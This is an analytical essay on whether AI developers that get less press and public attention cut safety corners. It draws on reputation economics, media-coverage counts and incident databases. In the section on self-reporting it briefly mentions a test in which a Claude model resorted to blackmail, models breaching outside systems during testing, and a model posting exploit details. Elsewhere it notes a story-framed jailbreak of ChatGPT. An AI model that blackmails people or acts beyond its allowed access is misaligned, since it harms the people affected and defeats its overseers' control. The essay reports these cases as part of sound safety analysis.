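# Uneven public scrutiny of leading and trailing AI developers

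## What does uneven scrutiny mean, and why might it affect safety?

Developers of large AI models do much of their safety work out of public view. They decide how long to test a model before release, which safeguards to build around it and how much to tell the public about its risks. Some of those decisions become public, and a developer that looks careless can then lose customers, staff, investment or political goodwill. That loss is its reputational penalty, and fear of it may keep a developer careful where no law requires it. But outsiders do not examine all developers equally. If journalists and officials mostly look at the best-known companies, a rival that few people follow might skip safety work and lose little, and the industry as a whole might be less careful than its best-known companies make it appear.

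Public scrutiny means critical examination of a developer by the press, regulators, users or outside researchers. These groups have different powers. A regulator can demand documents and impose fines, while a journalist depends on leaks and on what a company chooses to publish. Users notice faults in daily use and can leave. Researchers can test a model directly, sometimes before its release. The AI Security Institute (a British government body), METR (a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do) and a group named Frontier Design all tested Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 before it was released, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Such pre-release testing happens only when the developer agrees to it.

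Visibility is a looser notion, meaning how much outside attention a developer gets, whatever its cause or tone. A product launch can get wide coverage without any reporter asking about safety tests. Low visibility can also come with critical coverage. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a study for the media-monitoring firm CARMA, found that Elon Musk's company xAI drew only 6% of the coverage of AI companies in the first half of 2026, but that a noticeably high proportion of it was negative because of Musk himself, regulation and controversies around the company's chatbot, Grok.

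### Ahead in what?

A developer may lead because its models are the most capable, because it has the most users or because it is the most famous. These nearly coincide for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but other companies can lead in one sense and not in another.

A developer can lead in capability, users or fame, and each is measured differently. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index of capability. Figures on users come from news coverage. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger* (2026) reports estimates by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) covers Google's chatbot, and the trade publication Marketing-Interactive puts ChatGPT's share of user traffic at 80%. One measure of fame comes from Sanchis's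 evaluation of 6,006 articles from 500 large news outlets.

| Developer | Capability: best index score, 27 October 2026 | Users, 2026 unless stated | Fame: share of company coverage, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 57 | over 1 billion a month on mobile | 21% |
| Google (Gemini) | 50 | over 1 billion a month | 16% |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 58 | nearly 1 billion web visits a month | 17% |
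| DeepSeek | 32 (released models) | some part of the 20% of traffic outside ChatGPT (undated) | 2% |

The user figures are not strictly comparable, because some count visits and others count users, and one user can make many visits in a month. Even so, the ranking changes from column to column. Anthropic had the most capable model in October, by one point on the index, yet Andreessen Horowitz estimates that ChatGPT has about three times as many paying consumers in the United States as Claude. Google roughly matches OpenAI on monthly users but trailed it by seven points on the index.

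Fame moves for reasons of its own. Anthropic's share of coverage was 4% in 2025 and 17% in the following half-year, a jump that Sanchis puts down to the company's public clashes with the US government over export controls and military uses of AI. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the more awkward case. In 2025 its products featured in 19% of coverage against 11% for Gemini, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, although it was behind in capability and had at most a sliver of the traffic. (Its 2% in the table counts mentions of the company, a different measure, so the two figures do not by themselves show a fall.)

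The lead in capability is also short-lived. In November Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the same index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Later that month Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, while Gemini 4 Carbon still topped the blind user votes that the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Three companies could each claim first place within weeks. So "leading developer" means little unless one specifies in which respect, and "trailing developer" covers small firms, foreign firms and large firms that are catching up.

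### What counts as safety cutting

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes responsible development as a set of costly habits: testing a system's safety and security while building it, assessing its likely social effects before release, and being willing to delay a release or drop a project that fails. Safety cutting, by contrast, means skipping, shortening or weakening tests, safeguards or safety reports to save time or money.

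A company is safety cutting if it plans six weeks of tests on whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, then reduces them to one week because a rival has announced a launch date. Safety cutting also includes releasing the model while the filter that should block such requests still lets many through, or publishing no system card, the report in which a developer sets out a model's tests, risks and safeguards. It doesn't include replacing a poor test with a better and quicker one, or an accident that follows thorough testing.

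The definition includes the purpose of saving time or money, which outsiders seldom see. Some cuts are also much easier for them to see than others. Anyone can notice that a system card is missing, but outsiders usually learn that testing was shortened from six weeks to one only if someone who knows tells them. A developer that worries only about its reputation would therefore do best to make cuts where outsiders can't see them, and a count of published documents could miss those cuts.

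### How reputation can protect quality that buyers cannot see

The standard economic treatment of this problem is *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981). It models a market where no courts enforce promises and managers place no value on honesty. Before purchase, buyers can tell whether a product falls below some minimum quality, but not whether it exceeds that minimum. A firm can therefore profit by charging the high-quality price for a minimum-quality product, but only once, because the model assumes that every buyer hears of it by the next period and stops buying.

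Klein and Leffler show that the threat of losing future sales keeps a firm honest only if its price is above the cost of good quality, which gives it a stream of future income that cheating would destroy. Under perfect competition the price just covers that cost, so an honest firm earns nothing extra from its future sales and has nothing to lose by cheating. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality.

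The condition is short. Let *H* be the extra income that an honest firm earns in each period, *C* the income from one period of cheating, and *r* the interest rate per period. Honesty for ever is worth *H/r* today, and cheating once is worth *C/(1 + r)*. The firm stays honest when

*H/r > C/(1 + r)*, or equivalently *C/H < (1 + r)/r*.

At an interest rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 21, so cheating is profitable only if it brings in more than 21 times the income of an honest period. Reputation can therefore be a strong restraint if buyers find out about the cheating.

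Klein and Leffler note in a footnote that the short-run gain from cheating rises if buyers communicate imperfectly, forget, or are regularly joined by newcomers who know nothing of the past. A larger firm gains less from cheating because a customer's friends and relatives are more likely to have bought from it too. For AI, this footnote may matter more than their theorem. The same reasoning applies to uneven scrutiny of AI developers, since word about ChatGPT travels faster among its many users than word about a chatbot with few users.

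The size of the income at stake may differ too. In the price list that IT之家 published, a million tokens (fragments of words) of output cost $0.60 from DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and $50 from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. V4.1 Flash is also an open-weight model, meaning that DeepSeek releases its trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it without becoming a customer whom DeepSeek could lose. The low price doesn't prove that DeepSeek has little to lose from a scandal, because nobody can work out its profit margin without knowing its costs. Rasmusen and Perri (2001), in *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality*, criticised the Klein-Leffler model because it relies on buyers knowing the seller's costs. Buyers of AI don't know developers' costs, and they know even less about what a proper safety test costs.

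Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, apply this kind of reasoning to AI developers. Companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products, because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages, regulators step in, and a bad reputation reduces sales. The same incentives exist in AI but seem weaker. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and regulators and even the developer may be unable to measure it. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought anything, such as a defendant whom a biased risk-assessment tool scores unfairly, and these people cannot punish the company by buying elsewhere. Askell and colleagues list a costly loss of reputation among the consequences of unsafe products, but acknowledge in a note that the evidence for this link is more complicated.

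Competition adds to the pressure. A company that spends less on safety may move faster, which worsens its rivals' expected position in the race and gives them a reason to cut safety spending too. Askell and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. They say it requires at least a moderate advantage in being first, and they acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better. They also ask why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though speed is worth a great deal to them, and answer that regulation, liability and market forces make these companies bear more of the cost of their own failures. If they are right, safety depends more on reputation in AI than in pharmaceuticals, so gaps in reputational pressure matter more.

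### When does cutting pay?

A simple rule captures the developer's choice. Let *S* be what it saves by cutting, *p* the chance that outsiders find out, and *R* the reputational penalty if they do. A developer that cares only about its own gain cuts when

*S > p × R*.

Klein and Leffler's market is the special case in which exposure is certain (*p* = 1) and the penalty is all the extra income the firm would have earned later.

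The following invented numbers illustrate the rule. Cutting saves 10 units of money. A famous developer with many customers faces a 0.5 chance of exposure and a penalty of 100. Its expected loss is 0.5 × 100 = 50, more than the saving, so it does not cut. An obscure developer faces a 0.1 chance of exposure and, with fewer customers to lose, a penalty of 40. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 40 = 4, less than the saving, so it cuts. If reporters and researchers take more interest in the obscure developer and its chance of exposure rises to 0.3, its expected loss becomes 12 and it stops cutting, even though its customers, product and penalty have not changed.

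The obscure developer breaks even when its chance of exposure is 0.25, so extra attention that raises that chance from 0.1 to 0.2 would not change its decision. This is one reason a modest increase in scrutiny might have no visible effect. The size of the saving also matters. If the developer is desperate to catch up and cutting is worth 15 to it, an expected loss of 12 no longer deters it.

The three kinds of lead affect different variables in the rule. Fame probably has its largest effect on *p*, since reporters tend to investigate companies that interest readers. The number of paying users affects *R*. A developer's position in capability affects *S*, because saving a few weeks may be worth more to a company that is behind or barely ahead. A developer such as DeepSeek in 2025, which was much discussed but had few users, could have had a high chance of exposure and a small penalty, so the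 rule's result would depend on the actual numbers.

The rule leaves out fines, lawsuits and conscience. Askell and colleagues also mostly assume that companies want only profit. They say they do not believe this and treat it as a worst case, since the people who run and staff these companies often care what their products do. The rule also assumes that a developer can estimate *p* and *R*, but in practice developers guess. A developer that has watched a rival go through a scandal may overestimate both.

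### Four claims that could each be wrong

The argument that uneven scrutiny weakens safety runs through four claims. Evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The argument begins with the claim that the press, regulators, users and researchers watch trailing developers less closely. Counts of critical articles, investigations and independent tests would refute this if they were as high for trailing developers as for leaders. Total press mentions cannot settle it, because they measure visibility. Sanchis offers slight support for the claim, listing scrutiny of leading developers first among the drivers of coverage of safety commitments. Even good counts need careful interpretation, because a developer with few scandals may have escaped attention or may have done little wrong.

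The argument also requires scrutiny to restrain the developers it reaches. The controversies over ChatGPT and Gemini can help test this only if what each company did afterwards is known. The claim would fail if exposed developers carried on as before, or changed their publicity but not their tests. It would fail more seriously if they responded by publishing less, because scrutiny would then make later problems less likely to be exposed.

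The argument then concludes that trailing developers cut back on safety more than leaders do, and that they do so because fewer people are watching. If leading and trailing developers took equal care, the argument would be wrong. A gap in care, which safety ratings might reveal, would support only the first claim, because trailing developers may also have less money, fewer safety staff or more to gain from speed. A better test of the second claim is to compare developers of similar size and resources that receive different amounts of outside scrutiny, or to compare one developer's conduct before and after it became famous. If conduct does not change with the level of scrutiny, weak scrutiny is not the cause.

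The last claim is that reputation restrains the AI industry as a whole less than it seems to, because people judge the industry by the companies in the news, which reputation has already made more careful. This could be false even if all the earlier claims were true. If a few closely watched companies accounted for nearly all use and nearly all danger, careless developers elsewhere would add little to the total risk, and ChatGPT's 80% share of user traffic is some evidence for this. But traffic figures miss open-weight models that people run on their own machines, and one malicious user can do serious harm with a model that few people use. Refuting the claim would require showing that developers who get little scrutiny account for little of the risk as well as little of the traffic.

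## Do leading developers get more attention from the press and from users?

The broadest counts of press coverage come from the media-monitoring firm CARMA, which writes its AI studies for public relations professionals. Its *Hype, hope or harm?* covers 12,000 articles that 500 large news outlets in 37 countries published in 2025. OpenAI had 22% of the coverage of AI companies, more than five times Anthropic's 4%. Among products, ChatGPT featured in 36% of coverage, DeepSeek in 19%, Gemini in 11% and Claude in 4%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had 33% of the attention that went to AI leaders, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, had 4%.

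So the press looked most at the developer with the most users. The size of OpenAI's lead is less certain, because the sample is small for its purpose. It averages 24 articles per outlet for the year, or two a month, and a large newspaper prints more about AI than that. Parkin (2025), in *Media Insights*, an analysis for the PR-software firm Agility, counted about 70,000 media mentions of DeepSeek in part of a single week. CARMA must have worked from a selection, and a different selection might have changed the shares by several points. It is also unclear what total the product percentages are based on. CARMA describes ChatGPT's 36% as a share of all global coverage, while Marketing-Interactive's *Media optimism anchors global AI narrative despite gap in public trust* describes it as a share of coverage of AI products. Neither problem is likely to account for a gap of 22% to 4%.

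A more serious limit is that these counts leave out obscure developers. In the follow-up for the first half of 2026, Sanchis lists fifteen companies, with shares of coverage ranging from 21% for OpenAI to 1% for each of the last three. The shares add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that she divided the coverage among those fifteen alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together account for 54%. The French developer Mistral is missing, even though its chief executive is on her list of the ten most prominent AI leaders. A small developer that skipped its safety tests would probably not appear in a ranking like this, whatever the press wrote about it. CARMA's figures therefore compare only famous companies, although the worry about weak scrutiny is partly about lesser-known ones.

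### Attention without criticism

DeepSeek's 19% may be a counterexample to the claim that the press neglects trailing developers, depending on what the articles were about. Parkin's team sorted the coverage of 21 to 27 January 2025, the week in which DeepSeek's R1 model became a sensation, into five themes: the upset to the industry's ranking, good performance at low cost, the fall in share prices, the open release of the model, and risks. Much of the coverage was positive. The risks reporters wrote about were service outages, the security of a model that anyone can download, and the company's long-term prospects. The themes did not include how DeepSeek had tested R1 before releasing it.

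American articles already discussed concerns about national security and censorship in that first week, and CARMA lists bans on DeepSeek among the main AI stories of February 2025. This was real scrutiny, but a company can pass an inquiry into its ties to the Chinese state without having tested for dangerous uses. The coverage also brought OpenAI more publicity, since 35% of the DeepSeek stories mentioned OpenAI or ChatGPT, while only 5% mentioned Anthropic or Claude.

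Most mentions of AI companies involve no examination of them. Pew Research Center (2025) looked at respondents' web browsing and found that 52% had opened at least one news page containing an AI-related term. Usually the mention was incidental, such as a company's name in a story about the stock market. Only 8% had opened an article that discussed AI in depth. Journalists also often quote insiders. In Sanchis's count for early 2026, chief executives and other senior executives make up 55% of the main groups of commentators on AI, compared with 14% for academics and 3% for campaign groups and think tanks.

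Even critical articles seldom cover the dangers that pre-release testing is meant to catch. In Sanchis's breakdown of the reasons for distrust that appear in AI coverage, job losses rank first at 20%, and the chance that AI helps someone make biological, chemical or other dangerous materials ranks last at 1%. Among the public, 22% call this last danger a serious risk, though the survey let people choose as many risks as they liked. The press rarely asks about it, whether the developer is OpenAI or a small rival. If a leading developer shortened its tests for this danger, its extra coverage may therefore raise its chance of exposure only a little.

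OpenAI probably received more criticism overall than DeepSeek in the first half of 2026, though the figures allow only a rough comparison. Sanchis rates 28% of all AI coverage in that period as negative, up from 13% in 2025. If OpenAI's coverage was typical, its negative articles made up about 6% of all company coverage (28% of 21%), while DeepSeek's entire share, good and bad, was 2%. DeepSeek could have received more criticism only if fewer than one in ten articles about OpenAI were negative, which is hard to believe in a year of lawsuits and disputes over military contracts. The same calculation is inconclusive for 2025, because DeepSeek then had about half as much product coverage as ChatGPT and would have received as much criticism if its coverage was twice as negative.

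xAI is harder to fit into the argument. With 6% of company coverage in early 2026, it would have needed almost uniformly negative articles to match OpenAI's likely total. But Sanchis quotes four headlines as examples of negative AI coverage, and two of them concern xAI's chatbot Grok, while none names OpenAI. Part of the reason is what Grok did. After an update in late December 2025, users could have it sexualise photographs of real women and minors, and Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, cites an estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Another part is Elon Musk, who had about 30% of the attention paid to AI leaders in early 2026, more than Altman. A developer with few users can draw harsh coverage if its failing is blatant and its owner is famous. It doesn't follow that reporters would have noticed a quiet failing, or the same failing at a company nobody had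 heard of.

### Coverage per user

OpenAI also has far more users than its rivals, and more use creates more opportunities for harm. Its press coverage is disproportionate only if it gets more coverage relative to use than its rivals do.

For 2025, the ratio of coverage share to traffic share can only be rough, because Marketing-Interactive gives no source for its figure of 80% of traffic for ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 36% of coverage, so its ratio is 0.45. DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude together had 34% of coverage, counting an article twice if it featured two of them, and at most the remaining 20% of traffic. Their combined ratio is therefore at least 1.7, nearly four times ChatGPT's.

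The 80% figure may be too high. *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (Fortune, 2026) cites data from the app-analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants fell below half for the first time in 2026 and was 46.4% at the end of May, so its share in 2025 was above 50%. At exactly 50%, ChatGPT's ratio would be 0.72 and its three rivals' at least 0.68. Even this assumption, the least favourable to the rivals, puts them roughly level with ChatGPT.

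The figures for 2026 are better because both numbers in each ratio come from named sources. The table compares Sanchis's coverage shares with Sensor Tower's market shares and with a February survey of 5,119 American adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). The last column is useful only for comparing rows, since many people use several chatbots.

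| Company and chatbot | Share of company coverage, January to June 2026 | Share of assistant market, end of May 2026 | Coverage divided by market share | US adults who ever use it, February 2026 | Coverage divided by US use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 21% | 46.4% | 0.45 | 44% | 0.48 |
| Google (Gemini) | 16% | 27.7% | 0.58 | 24% | 0.67 |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | 9% | – | – | 17% | 0.53 |
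| Meta (Meta AI) | 4% | – | – | 14% | 0.29 |
| xAI (Grok) | 6% | – | – | 8% | 0.75 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 17% | about 10.3% | 1.65 | 6% | 2.83 |

OpenAI gets the most coverage overall but less per user than any other developer in the table except Meta. Anthropic gets between three and a half and six times as much per user as OpenAI. If anything, the table overstates coverage of Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's chatbots, because some of those companies' coverage must concern data centres, layoffs and other unrelated business. Anthropic's ratio would have been less than a quarter as high on the 2025 count. Its coverage rose because of a quarrel with the US government, which Sanchis thinks helped the company's reputation, so much of the extra attention was probably sympathetic.

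A developer deciding whether it can get away with a cut cares about the chance that anyone finds out. That depends on total coverage, since one reporter is enough to discover it, and by that measure OpenAI is the most exposed. Coverage per user is a better measure of whether scrutiny keeps pace with possible harm, and it shows the leader to be under-watched. A newspaper doesn't need ten times as many articles to expose a company with ten times as many users, but a failing that everybody missed would do ten times as much harm to those users.

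Global averages also hide a mismatch between where people use a product and where the press examines it. Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's market share at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba, and finds that few people use it in North America and Europe, according to AM 590 The Answer's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and has barred its own staff from using it. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) measures national AI use with anonymised data from the company's own software, adjusted for device ownership and internet access. If the DeepSeek estimates use the same method, they are probably unreliable for countries where Microsoft has few customers, but DeepSeek's share in China would still be high even if the 89% estimate were far off.

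Parkin's week of coverage was distributed quite differently, with 26.9% coming from the United States and 14.7% from China. American articles focused on the threat to American companies and national security. Chinese articles mostly celebrated a national success, although some mentioned censorship. One week of excited coverage is thin evidence, but it suggests that the sharpest criticism of DeepSeek appeared where few people used it. The company has few American customers to lose over a scandal in the American press.

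### What the public knows

Users can only hold a developer to account if they know it exists. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) draws on a YouGov survey about thirteen AI products, conducted in June and July 2025 with about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US). Awareness of ChatGPT ranged from 68% in Argentina to 79% in Denmark. Awareness of Gemini was 59% in the United States but 36% in Denmark. DeepSeek averaged 20%, which the Reuters Institute thinks may be due to the coverage of R1. Grok was below 20% outside the United States, despite its frequent headlines. Very few people in any of the six countries had heard of Claude.

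Anthropic was already a prominent AI company at that time, so public awareness tracked user numbers and news coverage much more closely than model quality. By the following February, 6% of American adults said they used Claude, still fewer than said they used Grok.

People can know a product without watching it critically. In the six countries, 29% of people said they trusted ChatGPT, 12 percentage points more than said they distrusted it. For Meta AI and DeepSeek, distrust exceeded trust by 4 points, even though four in five people had not heard of DeepSeek. Press coverage can therefore damage a trailing developer's reputation before it has won many customers. But for most of the thirteen products, so few people had an opinion that the shares for trust and distrust were both tiny.

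More users may not mean more critical users. A later Reuters Institute survey, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), found that 44% of chatbot users trusted the news chatbots give, compared with 17% of non-users. Trust is probably as much a cause of chatbot use as a result of it. Either way, ChatGPT's many users are disproportionately people inclined to believe it. Sanchis's surveys point in a similar direction, with public trust in AI rising by four or five points between 2025 and 2026 (she gives two sets of figures) while the press became more negative.

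ChatGPT's users have occasionally reacted as a group. Sensor Tower recorded a jump in people removing the app after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026. But the news media had widely reported that contract. Users can notice wrong or dangerous answers, but they can't tell whether a developer has shortened a test.

Survey evidence on individual brands is strongest for rich, English-speaking markets. In the United States, Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust over a year. xAI fell the most, by 5.5 points, while Gemini gained six. Critical coverage of Grok is an obvious explanation for xAI's drop, but the survey doesn't establish it.

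### Why incident counts follow the headlines

A database of harmful incidents seems to avoid relying on press coverage, since it records what AI systems did instead of how much journalists wrote. The best-known one lists 1,600 incidents. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to sort them by cause, severity and developer. OpenAI and Meta are among the developers that have appeared most often since 2015, with 14% and 10% of incidents. Almost half of the incidents have no known developer. If the percentages include these, OpenAI accounts for a little over a quarter of the incidents traced to a company. Its incident count jumped in 2023, just after it released ChatGPT.

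The underlying records, however, come from the AI Incident Database, whose contributors collect news reports and merge those about the same event. An incident normally enters the database only if a journalist covers it and someone submits the report. The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges some sampling bias and has not yet systematically checked its classifications. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that growing media scrutiny accounts for part of the recent rise in incidents.

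Press habits also affect which company gets blamed. When a scam circulates on Facebook or Instagram, Atherton said, reporters name Meta, which owns both, but not the tool the scammers used to make it. Meta's 10% therefore partly reflects where harmful material appeared, while the developer of the image or voice generator is counted in the "unknown" half. That half may well contain more than its share of obscure and open-weight models, because a company that runs its model on its own servers has records of who made what, while the developer of a model that people download and run themselves does not. But it could just as easily include many unidentified uses of ChatGPT.

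*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists by title the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026. Thirteen titles name OpenAI or one of its models, five name Grok, three name Gemini, two name Claude and none names DeepSeek. Of the eleven incidents listed under chatbots and self-harm, violence or similar dangers, nine involve ChatGPT. That proportion is close to the 80% traffic share that Marketing-Interactive reported for ChatGPT but nearly twice the share that Sensor Tower measured, so we can't tell from these few cases whether reporters single ChatGPT out. Grok has a third as many American users as Gemini but is named in more titles, which could be because it is notorious or because it is less carefully made.

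Three of the titles describe incidents inside China: a robot that kicked a boy, a robotaxi that struck two pedestrians, and an AI-generated picture that won a photography prize. If Microsoft's estimate is roughly right, a very large number of people in China were using DeepSeek at the time. Some of them probably had bad experiences that nobody reported or submitted.

Reports of manipulated videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton, an editor, to read the local press and work backwards through earlier cases, many of which had received little or no attention abroad. Thirteen of the 148 titles name Kosovo, a high number for so small a country. The count rose because he looked for incidents that had already happened. He warns readers not to treat such clusters, by country or by company, as a measure of how often harm occurs, and the same caution applies to gaps in the reports.

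Checking the database against its main counterpart, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, wouldn't help much. The Monitor also relies on media reports, and two databases that draw on the same newspapers would miss the same incidents. The working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* shows that press attention shifts between themes, with some risks receiving relatively less coverage over time.

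Outside researchers could correct for some of this imbalance, because they don't have to wait for a news story. Their choice of models has its own biases, which may favor models that get less coverage. Researchers can study an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's without the developer's consent, which they would need to test an unreleased model. But a finding about ChatGPT interests more readers. We can't tell from press counts which effect is stronger, so DeepSeek may receive more technical examination than its 2% of coverage implies.

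### Developers that report on themselves

Some scrutiny begins with what a developer discloses about itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) described a test in which the model resorted to blackmail. In November 2025, as Booth recounts, the company revealed that it had intercepted a large-scale cyber attack that used its coding assistant, Claude Code. One of the two Claude entries in Atherton's list concerns a model that posted details of a security exploit on public websites during an Anthropic evaluation. Outsiders would have struggled to discover any of this. A developer that ran no such tests, or kept the results to itself, would have given reporters none of this to write about and would have looked safer.

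Breaches during tests allow a closer comparison. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside systems during testing. Google confirmed similar breaches in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. Until that report, only Anthropic's breaches were public, so ranking the two companies by known failings would have been misleading.

This effect distorts comparisons between individual companies more than it changes the overall volume of coverage. Anthropic published the blackmail result and revealed the cyber attack in a year when it received 4% of company coverage. A later dispute with the government raised its share far more than these disclosures had. Few journalists seem to read safety documents. Sanchis finds that 47% of the coverage of whether AI companies govern themselves credibly concerns safety commitments, 39% concerns testing and only 5% concerns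 transparency reports.

Whether a developer discloses its failings also depends on how closely others are watching. Suppose a developer that admits a failing suffers only a fraction *d* of the penalty *R* it would suffer if a newspaper exposed it. Admitting the failing brings a certain penalty of *d × R*, and keeping quiet brings an average penalty of *p × R*, where *p* is the chance of exposure. A developer that cares only about its reputation therefore admits the failing when *d* is smaller than *p*. With the invented chances of exposure used earlier, the famous developer (*p* = 0.5) would do so if it cut the penalty by more than half, while the obscure one (*p* = 0.1) would need a cut of more than nine-tenths. A developer that few people watch thus has less reason to publish its failings, and when it doesn't publish them, reporters have less reason to start watching it.

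## What do the controversies over ChatGPT and Gemini show?

Counts of news coverage measure how much attention a developer gets, but not whether critics judge the same failing more harshly at one company than another. Between November 2022 and February 2024, Meta, OpenAI and Google each released a system that made up facts or gave biased output. Meta took its system offline within three days, OpenAI's became the best-known chatbot in the world, and Google's mistakes coincided with falls of tens of billions of dollars in its market value.

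### Galactica and ChatGPT

On 15 November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, along with textbooks, encyclopedias and other material. Meta promoted it as a tool that could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles (VentureBeat, 2023). Users of the public demo soon got it to write serious-sounding essays on the health benefits of eating ground glass, according to *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Al-Sibai, in *Facebook Takes Down AI That Churns Out Fake Academic Papers*, repeated a description of the model as "hilariously bad".

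Criticism led Meta to take down the embarrassing demo on its third day. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, defended the model and complained on Twitter that people could no longer have fun "casually misusing it". But the code was still available for anyone to use, as The Conversation noted, so a person who wanted to mass-produce fake papers could still do so.

OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen days later, on 30 November. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a research preview and admitted that it sometimes wrote plausible but false answers, showed bias and followed harmful instructions. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* describes how users confirmed all of this within a week. ChatGPT refused a direct request for advice on breaking into a house, but explained how to do it when a character in a story asked. It also wrote a program that favoured white men when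 rating scientists. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, temporarily banned ChatGPT's answers because moderators couldn't keep up with the misleading ones. OpenAI kept ChatGPT online, and a million people signed up within five days.

Most early users were delighted with ChatGPT. Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues (2022), in *I think this is the most disruptive technology*, collected 10,732 tweets from 5 to 7 December, sorted them into nine topics and read 100 tweets on each. Most were very positive, and the main worry was about students' essays. People who tweet about a product in its first week are mostly enthusiasts, so the tweets probably overstate how much people liked it. Journalists were friendly too. Popular Science's *OpenAI’s new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes* had a favourable headline, though the article warned that ChatGPT could spread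 misinformation and give dangerous answers. ChatGPT's faults were public knowledge from the start, but they did OpenAI very little harm.

### Different companies or different products?

Some people in the industry thought OpenAI was getting away with things that larger companies could not. In January 2023 a Google employee said people saw OpenAI as newer and more exciting than the established companies, with "fewer sins to pay for", according to *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*, a Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. This is one person's impression, and the employee had an obvious interest in the comparison.

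Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, had made a similar point before ChatGPT came out. The week after Meta withdrew Galactica, Ng (2022), in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, compared it with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the start-up Stability AI had released with few safeguards. He wrote that Stability AI had faced little criticism. He thought that a less famous or more trusted company than Meta would have had more leeway with Galactica, because many people blamed Meta's social networks for polarisation and disinformation. Ng didn't think the double standard was necessarily unfair, because a company's record matters and a large company can put a new product in front of far more people.

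Ng somewhat understated the criticism of Stable Diffusion. US Representative Anna Eshoo asked the White House to address its release in September 2022, and a group of artists sued Stability AI in January 2023. Galactica also differed from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in that it produced fake science in front of scientists, who could spot the errors and had good reason to resent them.

ChatGPT is a closer comparison, but the two models differed in more than who made them. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) presented its model as a new way of finding scientific knowledge, one that could improve on search engines. Such a tool is useless if people can't trust its facts, but a chatbot can satisfy a user by writing an amusing poem. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT on human ratings of its answers, partly so that it would refuse inappropriate requests. Galactica had no comparable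 training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told people not to rely on ChatGPT for anything important. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president for AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat that Meta had released Galactica without a guide to responsible use and had probably misjudged what people would expect of it.

On published tests, however, Galactica did not look like the more careless product. Taylor and colleagues ran one test that gives a model pairs of sentences and records how often it prefers the more stereotyped one. An unbiased model would do so 50% of the time. Galactica did so 60.5% of the time and a recent version of OpenAI's GPT-3 67.2%. On a test of truthfulness, Galactica scored 26%, against 21% for an older Meta model, though its makers acknowledged that this was still low. They didn't compare it with ChatGPT, which wasn't out yet. OpenAI gave no test scores in ChatGPT's launch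 post. If critics had been rewarding developers for publishing their safety tests, Meta should have received less criticism than it did.

Meta had also released a general chatbot, BlenderBot 3, three months before ChatGPT. LeCun later said that the public found it boring because Meta had made it safe, for example by having it change the subject when users asked about religion. It made racist remarks anyway, and Meta left it up. *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'* (Carpenter, 2023) describes a barrage of bad press. So BlenderBot was criticized harshly even though Meta didn't present it as a scientific reference. But BlenderBot was sometimes incoherent, and ChatGPT was much better to talk to. Meta's name probably made the criticism harsher, but no company released the same system under two names, so we can't tell by how much.

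When Meta released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, researchers had to fill in a form to get it. LeCun said this was because people had thrown "vitriol" at Meta over Galactica. A week after the release, someone posted a link to the model's parameters on the message board 4chan, and from then on the form did little to limit who could get the model.

### Google waits, then hurries

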